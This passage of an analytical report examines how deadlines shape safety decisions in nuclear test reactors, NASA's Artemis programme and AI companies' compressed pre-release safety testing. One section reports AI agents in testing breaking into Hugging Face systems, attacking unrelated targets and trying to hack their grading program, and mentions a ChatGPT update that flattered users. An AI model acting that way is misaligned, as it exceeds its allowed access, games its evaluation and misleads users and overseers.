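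The results of the word game only partly match this evidence. Students without a goal made 5.5 valid words a round, those with a goal made 5.8, and those who had a goal and also earned money made 6.2, but the differences were not statistically significant. Schweitzer and colleagues attribute this to their one-minute limit, because goals work largely by making people persist. Similar word tasks with longer limits have produced clear gains. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which goals failed to help with certain complex tasks, and others in which negotiators with challenging goals did better for themselves but reduced the joint profit.

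In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues accepted that hundreds of studies had found that goals improved performance, but argued that researchers had overstated the benefits and that goals also did systematic harm. One of their cases was the Ford Pinto. According to CBS News, Ford's managers demanded a car that weighed less than 2,000 pounds and cost less than $2,000. The designers succeeded partly by putting the fuel tank where a rear collision could make it explode.

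Locke and Latham replied in the same journal, accusing their critics of relying on anecdotes and of poor scholarship. They had a point about the Pinto, since nobody has counted the cars that met equally strict targets and were safe. The charge of relying on anecdotes is much less fair to the word game, which assigned goals at random. The critics' rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), compared goals to a strong medication that can help or harm and needs careful prescription and monitoring.

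The two sides disagree less about dangerous projects than their titles suggest. Most of the studies that favour goals measured how much people produced, which is weak evidence about the hazards they accepted to produce it. Locke and Latham's third condition also excludes many of the cases in this report, because a team that must fly by a certain day without killing anyone has two goals that can conflict. Their evidence is a good reason to expect people to get more done when they have a deadline, but it doesn't show that they will still do work that nobody counts, such as an inspection the schedule has no room for.

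One practical suggestion from this disagreement is to set goals for learning and improving instead of goals for an outcome. *How To Motivate Employee Performance Without Motivating Unethicality*, published in Science Trends, reports that learning goals can raise performance without a matching rise in dishonesty, because there is no single target to narrowly miss. For the R-16, a learning goal might have been to find every fault in a full rehearsal with the batteries on and the tanks empty. The designers could have set a date for that too, and missing it would have delayed them without killing anyone.

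## Programmes now running to political dates: US test reactors and Artemis

In May 2025 President Donald Trump set a goal of having three new experimental nuclear reactors reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of American independence. Four reactors did so. NASA's Artemis programme to return people to the Moon has also had political deadlines but has missed most of them. Critics of both programmes published warnings before anyone knew the outcome.

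### Thirteen months for three reactors

Trump's order *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (White House, 2025) required the energy secretary to approve at least three reactors, but made criticality by 4 July 2026 only a goal. It allowed other test reactors two years from a complete application to safe operation. When the order was signed, the anniversary was a little over 13 months away, and the department still had to set up the programme and choose the companies.

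Commercial reactors normally need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency. Trump put the test reactors under the Department of Energy, which also promotes nuclear power. Michigan Public's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries* (2025) reports that Seth Cohen, a department lawyer, told company heads in June 2025 that its safety officials would do "whatever we need" to keep the government from getting in the way of the deadline. Each applicant also got a team of helpers that reported directly to the energy secretary, Chris Wright. Until February 2025, Wright had been a director of Oklo, which had three reactors in the programme. The department had to judge reactors it wanted to approve, a conflict of interest like that of the Soviet ministries that helped choose their own inspectors.

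However, the department had chosen 11 projects and needed only three. If each had a one-in-three chance of being ready in time, independently of the others, the chance of at least three being ready would be about 77 percent, compared with 4 percent if the department had backed only three. The extra projects work like schedule margin, because officials can let a troubled project wait without missing the date.

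### Which reactors counted

Four reactors met the goal, according to the Department of Energy (2026). *US test reactors achieve milestones* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that a fifth, Oklo's, had followed by early August.

| Company and reactor | Place | Date of criticality | Scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares, Mark-0 | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June | Reactor Pilot Program |
| Valar Atomics, Ward 250 | Utah | 18 June | Reactor Pilot Program |
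| Deployable Energy, Unity | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June | Nuclear Energy Launch Pad |
| Aalo Atomics, Critical Test Reactor | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July | Reactor Pilot Program |
| Oklo, Groves | Texas | Announced by 6 August | Reactor Pilot Program |

Officials interpreted the goal loosely. Trump had asked for a pilot programme outside the national laboratories, but only Valar's reactor, of the four, was clearly outside one. Unity belonged to a successor scheme that the department launched in March 2026. If Unity is not counted, the third reactor to reach criticality was Aalo's, at 12:20 a.m. on 4 July, according to Aalo Atomics' *Aalo Achieves Criticality* (2026).

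The milestone was also modest, because all four reactors met it with a zero-power test, which New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* describes as running at only the minimum power needed for a chain reaction. Such a test produces almost no heat and little radioactive waste, so an accident would release far less radioactive material than one at full power. Unity's builders still had to test its inherent safety and run it at full power, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for third US reactor ahead of 4 July deadline* (2026).

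Aalo made the reduction in scope explicit. In *Aalo Atomics Unveils Critical Test Reactor*, Loszak (2026), presenting the project for the company, describes three stages: a test of the core, a separate plant without nuclear fuel to solve the problems of sodium cooling, and a full-power reactor. Aalo now plans to generate electricity in 2027. Starting with a low-power test is sensible on any schedule, so the date may have encouraged a safe order of work. But the companies also met the deadline before doing the most dangerous part.

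The companies tested real cores, and by late June Valar's reactor was producing tens of kilowatts of heat. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, therefore seems too harsh in calling the race "essentially an exercise in public relations" (Michigan Public, *Red, white and glowing blue*, 2026). But *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) reports that experts think it could be years before there are enough small reactors to supply much electricity.

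Aalo also built its reactor quickly. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear office from 2022 to 2024, had said that research reactors typically take at least two years to build. Aalo says it took less than eight months from groundbreaking. In March, Loszak said the groundbreaking ceremony had taken place six months earlier, which would make the total nearly ten months, still less than half of Huff's figure.

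### What the department cut

The department's internal safety rules, known as orders, cover everything from reactor design to guards. Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, compared more than a dozen rewritten orders with the old ones and found that officials had removed over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. Officials had given the new versions to the companies but not to the public.

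A count of pages is as crude a measure as a count of waivers, but some of the individual changes were substantial:

- Operators no longer had to keep radiation doses as far below the legal limit as was reasonably achievable.
- A reactor no longer needed a named engineer responsible for understanding each critical safety system.
- Officials replaced seven security directives, totalling over 500 pages, with one of 23 pages.
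- Workers could receive a higher dose before it triggered an official accident investigation.
- The old rules prohibited most discharges of radioactive material into public sewers, while the new ones said companies should avoid them.

The department also cut back environmental reviews. It rescinded its existing regulations on 30 June 2025, the deadline Trump had given it, according to Nuclear News' *DOE issues new NEPA rule and procedures* (2025). On 2 February 2026 it excluded advanced reactors from the usual reviews. Its notice invited comments until 4 March, a month after the exclusion had taken effect.

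The industry and the administration also wanted looser rules for reasons unrelated to the anniversary. At the signing, the head of the country's largest nuclear operator told Trump that regulatory delay "will absolutely kill you". Wright cited the radiation principle's cost and the scientific evidence as reasons to drop it. Huff, a critic of the secrecy, agreed that the principle was worth reconsidering because companies often applied it too strictly.

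The date better explains how the department made the changes. The rewritten orders were omitting the radiation principle by August 2025, months before Wright approved its removal in January. Officials could have published drafts and waited for objections, as the law requires for federal regulations, but that would have taken much of the 13 months. They put the orders online only after Brumfiel revealed them. Michigan Public's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the new orders maintained "safety and security standards".

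The cuts may not have saved much time. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump had fired, said that detailed rules help companies know what they must do. A company with a 23-page security order has fewer requirements to meet but must settle more questions with its reviewer. Several of the changes also mattered less for a zero-power test than for later reactors, because workers receive little radiation from a core that has hardly run.

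### What the department kept

The reactors still needed approved safety analyses, and separate teams checked the companies' readiness before start-up by reading documents, interviewing staff and watching demonstrations on site. The Department of Energy's *EM Specialists Help DOE Achieve Criticality Milestones for Advanced Reactors* (2026) records that 17 people from the department's environmental cleanup office took part in these reviews. They also checked how the companies had dealt with the faults found, which the department divided into "pre-start" and "post-start" findings. The post-start findings resemble the unfinished work listed on a Soviet acceptance certificate.

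Borrowing reviewers was sensible, given that the department did not want to move its date. In November it had asked universities for volunteers because it expected to be short of staff. The following January, about 30 of its own experts and a dozen from the NRC were reviewing 11 designs, or roughly four people per design. Unlike the new testers in the rocket example, the borrowed experts presumably knew nuclear safety already, though not necessarily these designs.

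Some projects were simply late. In March Loszak expected Aalo's reactor to go critical "in a matter of weeks", but it took 15 weeks. Radiant said in June that it would probably miss the anniversary, and it was still moving components into its test building in the last week of the month, according to Nuclear News' *INL hosts talk of nuclear successes, next criticalities* (2026). By August Deep Fission had only got its safety design approved. Eight of the original 11 projects missed the date, which suggests that officials did not force every company through. But two reactors were already critical by 25 June, so most of the pressure must have fallen on Aalo and Deployable. That day Wright announced that he had authorised Aalo to proceed, calling it "ready to go".

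### How little four safe start-ups can show

Allison Macfarlane, another former NRC head, had warned in December 2025, "This is how to have an accident." The department's account of the four start-ups, published on 14 July, mentions no accident. If nothing went wrong, four successes still cannot rule out an accident rate as high as 53 percent, by the same calculation used for the Saturn V. Nobody thinks the rate was anywhere near that high, but this confidence comes from the physics of a zero-power test and the reviews beforehand, with very little added by the four successes.

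A small reactor at low power can still kill the people beside it. In 1961 an army reactor in Idaho that had been shut down for maintenance killed its three operators when one of them pulled a control rod out too far. The danger to the public is much smaller, and the nuclear engineer Nick Touran is probably right that the worst accident is less severe in a small reactor than in a large one. Minor incidents would be harder to detect under the new rules, because companies must keep fewer records and a worker can receive a larger dose before anyone must investigate.

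The date's main effect on safety may come later. The NRC has agreed to create a faster route for designs that the department has approved and tested, and said it would build on sound safety analysis, "not repeat it". Macfarlane wants the NRC to do its own analysis. If reviewers missed a fault in their hurry, a company could reproduce it in dozens of commercial reactors running at full power. The officials responsible for R101 skipped a trial of one airship, whereas here an anniversary may have helped to weaken the checks on a whole industry. The worry is reasonable, but no such fault is known so far.

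### The moving date of the Moon landing

Artemis has had a series of political dates. In March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence told NASA to land astronauts on the Moon within five years, instead of in 2028 as it had planned. Like Kennedy's goal for Apollo, this date came from a politician, but Congress never increased NASA's budget nearly as much as it had in the 1960s. NASA moved the landing to 2025, then to September 2026, then to mid-2027. In December 2025 Trump ordered a return by 2028. Two months later NASA's new head, Jared Isaacman, assigned the landing to a later mission, Artemis IV, in 2028, its original target year. The choice of years looks political, because 2028 is the last full year of Trump's second term, and 2024 would have been if he had won in 2020.

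These delays are evidence that NASA did not launch whatever it had when a date arrived. The lander was not ready, and an order could not make it ready. In September 2025 a member of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, warned that SpaceX's lander could be years late for a 2027 landing. The panel also objected to how many things NASA planned to do for the first time on Artemis III. Isaacman's plan changed that mission to a rehearsal in Earth orbit, where the crew would practise docking with a lander. Adding a test flight is the opposite of what Soviet officials did before Soyuz 1, though it also let NASA keep a crewed launch in 2027.

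### Flying with the same heat shield

NASA's hardest safety decision concerned Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon without a landing. The Orion capsule had returned from the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022 with charred material missing from more than 100 places on its heat shield. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen again and then come down. Engineers concluded that heat had kept producing gas inside the shield during this manoeuvre, and that the trapped gas had cracked the outer layer. They reproduced the cracking in ground tests.

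By then workers had already fitted a shield of the same type to the Artemis II capsule. In December 2024 NASA decided to keep it and change the re-entry path so that the shield would spend less time in the conditions that had caused the cracking. It planned to use a more permeable material on later capsules. NASA said its tests and analysis showed the crew would be safe, and instruments on Artemis I had recorded comfortable cabin temperatures. Replacing the shield would also have caused a long delay, so the schedule favoured the same choice as the engineering argument. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had long worked on heat protection, argued publicly that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to fly.

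NASA had spent two years investigating the damage to the heat shield, far more than it did about the Shuttle's foam before the Columbia accident. It also postponed Artemis II from September 2025 to April 2026, partly because of the shield. It did not test the new re-entry path without a crew. Such a flight would have been the most direct test, but it would have used up a very expensive rocket and probably delayed the crewed mission by years.

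Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026, and its four astronauts returned safely nine days later. Suppose someone had thought before launch that the chance of a fatal heat shield failure was equally likely to be 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000. After one safe return, they should still think there is a 49 percent chance that the 1 in 20 figure is right. The condition of the recovered shield is much better evidence than the crew's survival, because engineers can measure how much material it lost and compare that with their predictions.

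## Reports and disclosures: release dates and safety testing at AI companies

NASA spent two years studying the damage to Orion's heat shield before flying a crew. In 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tested a new AI model for catastrophic dangers in one week, after its leaders had chosen the launch date. The two jobs are too different to compare directly, but an AI company has to decide every few months how much testing is enough.

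Before releasing a model, a company usually runs a safety evaluation, which tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as helping somebody build a biological weapon. There is good evidence that OpenAI's release dates have shortened these tests, but much less evidence that a shortened test let a dangerous fault through.

### One week for GPT-4o

In summer 2023, OpenAI promised the White House it would test new models rigorously. That autumn it announced a preparedness team to measure catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first major chance to use the team's new procedure.

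Some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests to meet the May launch date, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the Post's three sources, all of whom withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

A member of the preparedness team, also unnamed, confirmed that the tests took one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but thought a week was enough. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. The two sides therefore agree that the tests took a week and that the timing was tight, and disagree only about whether the tests suffered. This agreement is unusually good evidence that the date had an effect, since Columbia's managers denied even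 that there was pressure. The party is weaker evidence, because many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and a company can plan a celebration without having decided to ignore a bad result.

In April, OpenAI's leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had also agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the new tests revealed anything alarming. The team held rehearsals for weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as they had the final model, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. With this plan, OpenAI could have kept the launch date without releasing a model that had produced alarming test results. Nedelin had no such option with the R-16, because no second missile could have been ready before the anniversary.

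But the plan depended on somebody recognising an alarming result quickly. The Safety Advisory Group, which studies a scorecard of risks and advises OpenAI's leaders, was told in advance that it would have limited time. If a result had been ambiguous, the group would have had little time to interpret it, much like Hans Bethe two days before Trinity.

William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left before the GPT-4o tests, so if he was right, they were not an isolated case. The preparedness team's representative said the team had agreed after those tests, "Let's not do it again." Held said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

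### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time. According to City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, testers now had days to test the most powerful models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* repeat the finding, but all three rely on the Financial Times, so they count as one piece of evidence.

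If GPT-4o had only a week of safety testing in May 2024, most of the drop from six months had already happened by then, so the Financial Times may have described an established practice more than a new cut. Either way, the extra time Held had promised does not seem to have lasted.

GPT-4 is also an awkward comparison because it was a large step beyond its predecessor, and its six months probably included time spent improving the model as well as testing it. A model that differs little from one already tested may need fewer new tests. Suppose a company that once tested one model for 26 weeks now releases six in the same period, each a small improvement tested for a week. Total testing has fallen from 26 weeks to six, but the testers have six chances to notice a dangerous trend instead of one. This could be safer if the improvements are small, though the company needs the tests to find out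 whether they are.

When the publication Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. A policy can make short tests more reliable by specifying in advance what testers must look for and what result should stop a launch, but it is not evidence of how long the testers had.

Safety reports also ran late. Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI launched both Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and GPT-4.1 on 14 April before publishing their safety reports. The staff may have finished the tests before each launch and not the writing, but outsiders could not check the results before people started using the products. Companies also have less incentive to finish outstanding work after a launch, as Soviet builders did once a State Commission had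 accepted an unfinished power station.

### A faster pace in 2026

OpenAI was releasing models faster in 2026, according to a staff memo from Mark Chen, its chief research officer. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* quotes the memo, in which Chen wrote that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that "release cycles have come down greatly". He was explaining why the demands on safety kept increasing and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so the memo is good evidence that releases were coming faster. It is not evidence that each test had become shorter, because a company can hire more testers or automate their work.

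The memo also announced that OpenAI was merging its safety and research groups under Mia Glaese, who reports to Chen. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was to leave at the end of July. The Next Web lists three earlier safety teams that OpenAI had broken up, in May 2024, October 2024 and February 2026. It also quotes a favourable description of the merger that promises a "more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", presumably for the safety staff. Safety staff who help choose a launch date can leave time for testing, which the GPT-4o testers could not do. But they also share responsibility for meeting the date, and may find it harder to object the week before.

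David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in early October 2026. Explaining his resignation in The Atlantic, he wrote that the company's sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Twelve reports over his three and a half years there is an average of one every three and a half months. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

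Robinson is a better witness than an anonymous source because he did the work himself and readers can judge his motives. He does not seem to have acted out of resentment, since Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as calling his former colleagues smart people who "try to make good choices". He mainly criticized the company's habit of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argues that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (*Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Chen, 2026).

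One of Robinson's examples fits poorly with a complaint about release dates. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading their work. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but he says similar, less severe incidents had happened there too.

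The agents went out of control during testing, so a later release date would not have prevented it, and a longer test might have given them more opportunities. Hurry could still have contributed if it made the engineers less careful about isolating the agents, but a general complaint about the company's culture is not enough to show that it did. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic, after disclosing breaches of its own on 30 July, said it had stopped testing its AI on cybersecurity problems. Stopping the tests removed one danger but also suspended a way of finding out what the models could do.

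### Whether launches follow rivals

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. The Post's sources said that OpenAI's leaders had set the date but gave no reason for it. If the leaders wanted to announce before Google, the date was almost as hard to move as Lord Thomson's return for the Imperial Conference.

Close release dates are weak evidence that AI companies are reacting to each other, because the industry releases so much. Tech Brew (2026) reported more than 20 model updates from OpenAI alone. If a company's rivals released a combined 40 models and updates a year on random days, there would be a 28 percent chance of at least one coming out within a day of any given launch, and an 81 percent chance of one coming out within a week. Commentators would see many apparent responses to rivals even if no company paid any attention to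 the others.

Repeated launches one day before a rival's event would be stronger evidence of deliberate timing than launches in the same week, because rivals announce their events long in advance. They still wouldn't show whether the timing reduced safety testing. A company that holds a finished model for two weeks to upstage a competitor has more time to test it, while one that brings a launch forward by two weeks has less, and the public dates could look the same. An investigator would need to know when the final version reached the testers and whether anyone moved the launch afterwards.

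### Delays, partial releases and withdrawals

AI companies do postpone releases. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying a model called Astra because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In October, Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) mentioned that OpenAI had delayed a release over safety concerns, though this may be the same delay. In November, Anthropic revealed that it had delayed training a model, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. So a release date does not bind an AI company as tightly as Potsdam bound Groves. However, the companies choose which delays to announce, and outsiders cannot count how often staff asked for more time and did not get it.

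A company can also release part of a product first, as OpenAI did when it held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features to continue its safety work. *Trump Pushes OpenAI to Stagger GPT-5.6 Release* (Curry, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan in June 2026 to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners, reportedly after requests from the US government. A small group of users can find faults before millions of people depend on the model, and the company has not yet missed any public date if they do.

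A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and removed it within days. Being able to withdraw a product reduces how much testing makes sense before release. In the rocket example, where an accident did 1,000 units of damage, the best launch was in week 23. If withdrawal limited the damage to 500 units, the best launch would be in week 16, at a 4 percent risk. If it limited the damage to 100 units, testing before launch would not be worthwhile, and the best plan would be to release the product immediately and watch it closely.

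That is roughly the argument for OpenAI's approach. It is a good argument when the danger is flattery but a poor one when the danger is hacking, because an attacker who has stolen data keeps it after the company withdraws the model. It also fails for models whose files people have downloaded, since no one can recall them. Robinson's point about growing failures is that models are moving from dangers like flattery towards dangers like hacking, in which case testing times should be getting longer.

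Measuring tests in days may also exaggerate the decline. If software can now try a million dangerous requests overnight, one day of testing may cover more than a month did in 2023. But some work cannot go much faster, such as testing whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model's help, or having an independent expert think about a strange result. Automated tests also check mainly for dangers somebody has already thought of. Safety staff probably need the most time when a model does something new.

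### Closer to a flight rate than an anniversary

OpenAI set GPT-4o's release date for reasons unrelated to testing, and could have moved it. Its delay of Astra suggests that moving such a date can do little harm to a company's public standing. The commercial cost may be much larger, because customers can go to a rival that week. This makes the dates hard to classify, since the people who decide whether a model is safe enough work for the people who would lose the money. FDA drug reviewers, by contrast, faced deadlines that others had set and did not profit from the sales.

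The GPT-4o testers knew which catastrophic abilities they were looking for and did not expect to find them. OpenAI did not knowingly release a model its tests had found dangerous. If it accepted a hazard, it did so by limiting how long anyone could look for dangerous abilities. The release date shortened both the tests and the advisory group's study of the results.

It is much less clear that more testing time would have revealed a problem. Neither OpenAI nor its critics in the Post's report named a dangerous ability that the week of testing had missed. With no known fault, GPT-4o resembles a rushed Shuttle flight that landed safely, and people may take its release as proof that a week of testing is enough.

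Amodei thinks slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to be worth studying for the most serious dangers, whereas current ones are a "gold mine of insight". If he is right, testing times should have grown as models improved, but OpenAI reportedly cut them from six months for GPT-4 to days or weeks for its successors.

A single launch such as GPT-4o's resembles an anniversary because it has a fixed day and a party, but the pace that Robinson and Mark Chen describe is closer to the promised flight rate that strained the Shuttle programme before Challenger. Suppose a team needs three weeks to test each model. If the company releases a model every 12 weeks, the team has nine weeks left to follow up odd results and invent new tests, but if it releases one every four weeks, the team has only one week left. If testing then overruns by two weeks, the team starts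 on the next model a week late and has no spare time for it. Each release date is reasonable on its own, and postponing one launch by a few days hardly helps.

The comparison has limits. NASA had promised its customers a number of flights, while AI companies mostly respond to each other. A Shuttle launch also could not be stopped for a fix once a booster had lit, whereas an AI model can be patched after release. And a frequent schedule can help safety, because missing a date matters less when another comes soon. An engineer whose safeguard is not ready for the March model can put it in the June one, provided that managers are willing to hold back the features that need it. If they release those features in March anyway, the June date only gives them an excuse for releasing without the safeguard.

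### Rules that set a shortest wait

Most of the dates in earlier sections were deadlines, but a rule can instead set the earliest day something may happen, as in the proposal to hold December drug approvals until after the holiday. Suppose a rule had required 30 days between the final version of GPT-4o and its launch. With the model finished only about a week before 13 May, OpenAI would have had to wait until early June or launch the earlier version. To keep the 13 May launch, it would have had to freeze the model's design by mid-April.

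However, a minimum wait does not require a company to test its model during that time. The company could use the 30 days for marketing instead. The wait also applies equally to harmless and dangerous models unless someone decides which models it covers.

The US government adopted a weaker measure on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order, directed officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Developers could use it to give the government access to their most capable models for "up to 30 days" before releasing them to other trusted partners. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could give the government only three. It could also give no access without breaking any rule, since the order states that it creates no mandatory licensing. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, based on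 a secret test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a model that was dangerous only in biology might not qualify.

A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. The government finished the framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a licensing system in practice. If Conner is right, companies may feel obliged to give the government its full 30 days despite the word "voluntary". But without the text, outsiders can't tell how long officials have or what they do if they find a problem.

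In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and government agencies or organisations they license would also test it. The principles include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen. A company could sell a model with significantly greater abilities from the first day of this period, but nobody could use it to improve future frontier models until the period ended. The purpose is to slow the process in which each AI system helps to build a stronger one.

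Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version of the wait on its own. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was scornful of this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and had credited Amodei with wanting to slow to 50. He now thought 85 was nearer the truth. He imagines six more generations of Anthropic's models before AI reaches a critical level, so the waits would add at most 84 days in total.

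The forecaster Eli Lifland is more favourable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version, if kept up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. By the same model, Anthropic's six-week training delay gains only two or three days, because its other research continued. Lifland thinks that figure is a slight underestimate.

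A wait tied to how a company uses a model may gain more time than a longer delay to one training run. It also avoids some arguments about whether a particular model is safe. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases. Lifland agrees but expects disputed judgments because the science of risk assessment is still poor. Counting 60 days is easier than judging safety, though officials would still have to decide which models are significantly more capable than the last.

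Requiring every company to wait could also remove much of the commercial reason to hurry. Suppose that in the rocket example a company loses 10 units for each week of delay, 2 from the delay itself and 8 from customers who leave for a rival. If it acts alone, its best choice is to launch in week 7, when the risk is 10 percent. If all its rivals have to wait too, it keeps those customers, the weekly loss falls to 2 units, and its best choice is to launch in week 23, when the risk is 2 percent. The companies cannot simply agree on this among themselves. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

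## Announced dates for artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The heads of the leading AI companies have repeatedly given dates for it, the nearest being the end of December 2026. These dates may be only guesses, unlike the date of a model launch, which is a fixed day for a finished product. An AGI date can lead people to accept a hazard only if somebody has to meet that date.

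### Forecasts, targets, promises and national goals

Targets, promises to investors and national goals for AGI can all carry a penalty for missing the date, like the holiday in the rocket example. A target commits an organisation's own staff. A promise to investors adds people who may withdraw their money, and a national goal adds officials who answer to a government. A forecast can hardly carry such a penalty, because a speaker who turns out to be wrong loses some credibility but has not missed a deadline.

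The classes can be hard to tell apart when the forecaster also runs the work. Employees may take their chief executive's prediction as an instruction. NASA's estimate for launching Node 2 became something like a pledge once the agency's leaders had staked their credibility on it.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, appears to face little penalty for his forecasts. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) quotes Musk's April 2024 forecast that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025. In August 2026, Musk wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus, a persistent critic, says Musk postponed the date by two years. That is mostly fair, though the new claim leaves out physical work. Jin (2026) reports in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* that Musk said in September that AI would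 surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. Musk may give his engineers stricter dates in private, but he seems able to change the public ones easily.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, which means between January 2027 and January 2028. Kanchwala quotes this prediction alongside a newer forecast from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

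Hassabis has moved his date earlier. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, recalls that he used to say artificial general intelligence was five to ten years away. In June 2026 he said three to five years, according to the Chinese news site The Paper (2026), and in October he said two to three. His range was mid-2029 to mid-2031 in June and late 2028 to late 2029 in October, so its start moved about eight months earlier and its end about 20 months. Forecasters ought to change a date when the evidence changes, whereas moving a target date usually means that the work is late.

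On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal," as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports. These dates are targets for OpenAI's own staff to meet, although The Information called them a "very specific prediction".

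Two Chinese government plans set national goals for AI with target dates, but neither gives a date for AGI. The "AI Plus" policy, published in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, aims for AI devices and agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. A 2017 plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Officials who must report a percentage may hurry to install AI systems or count them generously, much as Soviet managers did with plan targets, but that is a different hazard from rushing to build a more powerful system.

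| Speaker and date | Claim or goal | Due | Class | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Forecast | Missed |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | January 2027 to January 2028 | Forecast | Open |
| Chinese government, August 2025 | Wide use of AI devices and agents | 2027 and 2030 | National goal | Open |
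| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Target | OpenAI declared it met |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Target | Open, date unchanged |
| Altman, August 2026 | Internal system he would call AGI | End of 2026 | Forecast or target | Open |
| Musk, August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Forecast | Open |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Forecast | Open |

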